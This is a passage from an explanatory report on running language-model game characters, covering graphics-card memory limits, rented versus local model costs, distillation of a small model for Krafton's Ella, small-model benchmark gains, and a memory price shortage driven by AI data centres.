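Ten separate copies of the 2-billion-parameter model, each with its own prompt, would take 13 GB, more than an 8 GB card could hold even with the game switched off. Sharing one copy among the ten characters reduces this to 4 GB and also reduces the amount of data read from memory. But 4 GB is still twice what the game leaves free, and if all the characters speak at once, they also need more memory bandwidth than the game leaves free.

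Ten shopkeepers in a town would seldom need to speak at once, so the game could keep only the current speaker's record in video memory and move the other nine to the PC's main memory until the player approached someone else. The ten would then need little more video memory than one.

Ten teammates in a battle are harder to run, because they may all need to respond to the same explosion. If each has 100 new tokens to process, the last would start to answer after about three seconds. A studio could give most of them ready-made reactions and use the language model for only one or two, or it could require a more powerful graphics card.

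### Renting the model instead

If the model runs in a data centre, the player's graphics card hardly matters. Krafton tested this setup and found that network delay and the model's response time often made Ella too slow for combat. Ubisoft's 1.5-second response time may be fast enough for orders given before a fight, but it depends on someone else's servers. During GamesBeat's visit, some responses took a couple of seconds. Tommy Thompson, who organises a conference on AI in games, blamed the delays on heavy demand after Google released a new model.

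At the GPT-5.6 Luna prices given earlier, the cost depends mainly on how often the model has to process the character's prompt. The number of replies in each case below is an assumption.

| | Shopkeeper | Teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens |
| Reply | 50 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Replies per hour | 60 | 240 |
| Cost per player-hour | $0.04 | $0.35 |

Speech recognition and a synthetic voice would cost extra, while discounts for repeated text could reduce the bill. At these rates, 100 hours of play would cost the studio $4 with the shopkeeper and $35 with the teammate. The teammate would use up half of a one-time $70 purchase price. *PUBG* is free to play, so Krafton would also pay for players who never spend anything.

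A studio could pass the cost on through a subscription, but if it ever closed the service, the characters could no longer speak.

With a local model, the player pays for the electricity and the graphics card instead. If the character accounts for a tenth of the power used by a 170-watt card, the electricity costs about a third of a cent per hour at $0.17 per kilowatt-hour. But a $2,500 card costs as much as about 7,000 hours with the rented teammate, so running the model locally saves money mainly for people who already own a suitable card.

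Rapidly falling token prices also weaken the financial case for local models. But cheaper tokens don't reduce network delay, and an offline player still can't use a rented model.

### Moving the cost to the developer

Krafton could use such a small model partly because it had distilled it from a larger one. The developers put a detailed description of Sanhok, its items and what Ella could do in the prompt of a large language model, which generated examples of good responses, including when to look something up. Krafton then trained the small model to imitate these examples, so it could respond in the same way without needing the whole description in its prompt each time.

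In an invented example, the teacher has 70 billion parameters and answers a million 3,000-token prompts with 50-token replies. This takes about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 17 days on one H800 at 30% of its peak speed. If 2,000 tokens of each prompt describe the game, the studio can remove them before training the small model. One training pass over the shortened examples then takes about 12 hours on the same chip.

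The studio pays for this once, however many people play. Players don't have to run the teacher, whose parameters would fill 35 GB even at 4 bits each, more than an RTX 5090 can hold. Each player's card also stores 2,000 fewer tokens, which saves another 0.2 GB. The studio does most of the computation in advance, and the teacher's developer has already paid to train the teacher.

But the character may need more training when the game changes. PUBG warned that Ella might know little about items added after May, such as a new weapon grip. A developer could give a rented model a description of the grip on the day it appeared. Krafton could also add the grip to the dictionary of weapons and rules that Ella consults, but she might need more training to learn when to use it.

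Distillation also works best for a narrow job. Krafton needed examples from only one map and one mode. Training a shopkeeper who could discuss anything would require far more varied examples, and a model with 2 billion parameters might be too small to learn everything in them.

### Better small models, more expensive memory

Local characters should improve even if players keep the same cards, because small models are improving quickly. Epoch AI collected scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of very difficult science questions:

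| Model | Date | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7.2 billion | 18% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | 8.0 billion | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61% |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4.2 billion | 61% |

Within just over two years, a model about the size of Ubisoft's local one scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4 with about 1/400 as many parameters. A game character would benefit less than this suggests, because the two highest scores come from models that can write out long reasoning before they answer. At ten tokens a second, a thousand tokens of reasoning would keep a player waiting for 100 seconds.

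LMArena ratings, which come from people comparing two chatbots' answers, measure something closer to what a character needs. Mistral 7B is rated 1,113, and Llama 3 8B, released about six months later, is rated 1,225. On the Elo scale, that gap means people would prefer the newer model about two times in three, which is a real but much less dramatic improvement.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card could run models that match the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. The estimate also assumes that the model has the whole card to itself, so a character that shares an 8 GB card with a game must be further behind. Ahmad Osman, whose forecast is described by AI Engineer (2026), is more cautious. He expects one RTX 5090 to match GLM 5.2, a large open model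 of 2026, by about late 2027.

Players are finding it harder to buy better machines. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports a December forecast from the market research firm IDC that average PC prices in the last quarter of 2026 will be 34.8% higher than a year earlier. IDC expects prices to rise another 15.7% in 2027 and fall slightly in 2028, but not to their 2025 level. It also expects PC shipments to fall to 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that memory costs are pushing affordable PCs out of the market.

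IDC mainly blames AI data centres. Long-term contracts and orders for AI now take up about half of memory makers' available capacity, and new factories due in 2028 will supply AI and servers first because those sales are more profitable. The data centres that could run a studio's characters are therefore competing for memory with the PCs that could run them locally.

IDC does not expect relief before the second half of 2028. Earlier in the year, IDC (2026) had expected none before the end of 2027, so the later date may also prove optimistic. These forecasts are for whole computers rather than graphics cards, but they still matter because a character needs main memory as well as video memory. Ella's recommended machine has 24 GB of main memory.

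Despite the shortage, players can run a better small model on the graphics cards they already own as soon as a studio releases it. So over the next two years, local characters will probably improve more through software than through new hardware. But a studio whose characters need 12 GB of video memory may have to wait longer than it planned until enough customers have suitable cards.

Phones face the same shortage. IDC expects the average phone price to reach $682 in 2027 and shipments of phones under $200 to fall to 180 million, from 533 million in 2025. Some studios are still designing for phones. Takahashi (2026), in *Studio Atelico launches AI engine built to run on-device inside games*, reports on *Bobium Brawlers*, a game in which the player describes a character and the phone generates its portrait and a playable deck of cards. The game is turn-based, so a short wait does little harm.

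Atelico has also shown a shopkeeper that runs on the player's own hardware. When the player makes an offer for a sword, the shopkeeper remembers a higher offer from the day before and raises his price. Creative Bloq's *Atelico AI Engine for Unreal Engine, Godot and Unity gives game NPCs* points out that games have remembered players' decisions for decades, and that a shopkeeper who refused to sell an essential sword could stop the story. A hand-written rule could produce the same haggling without a language model by storing one number.
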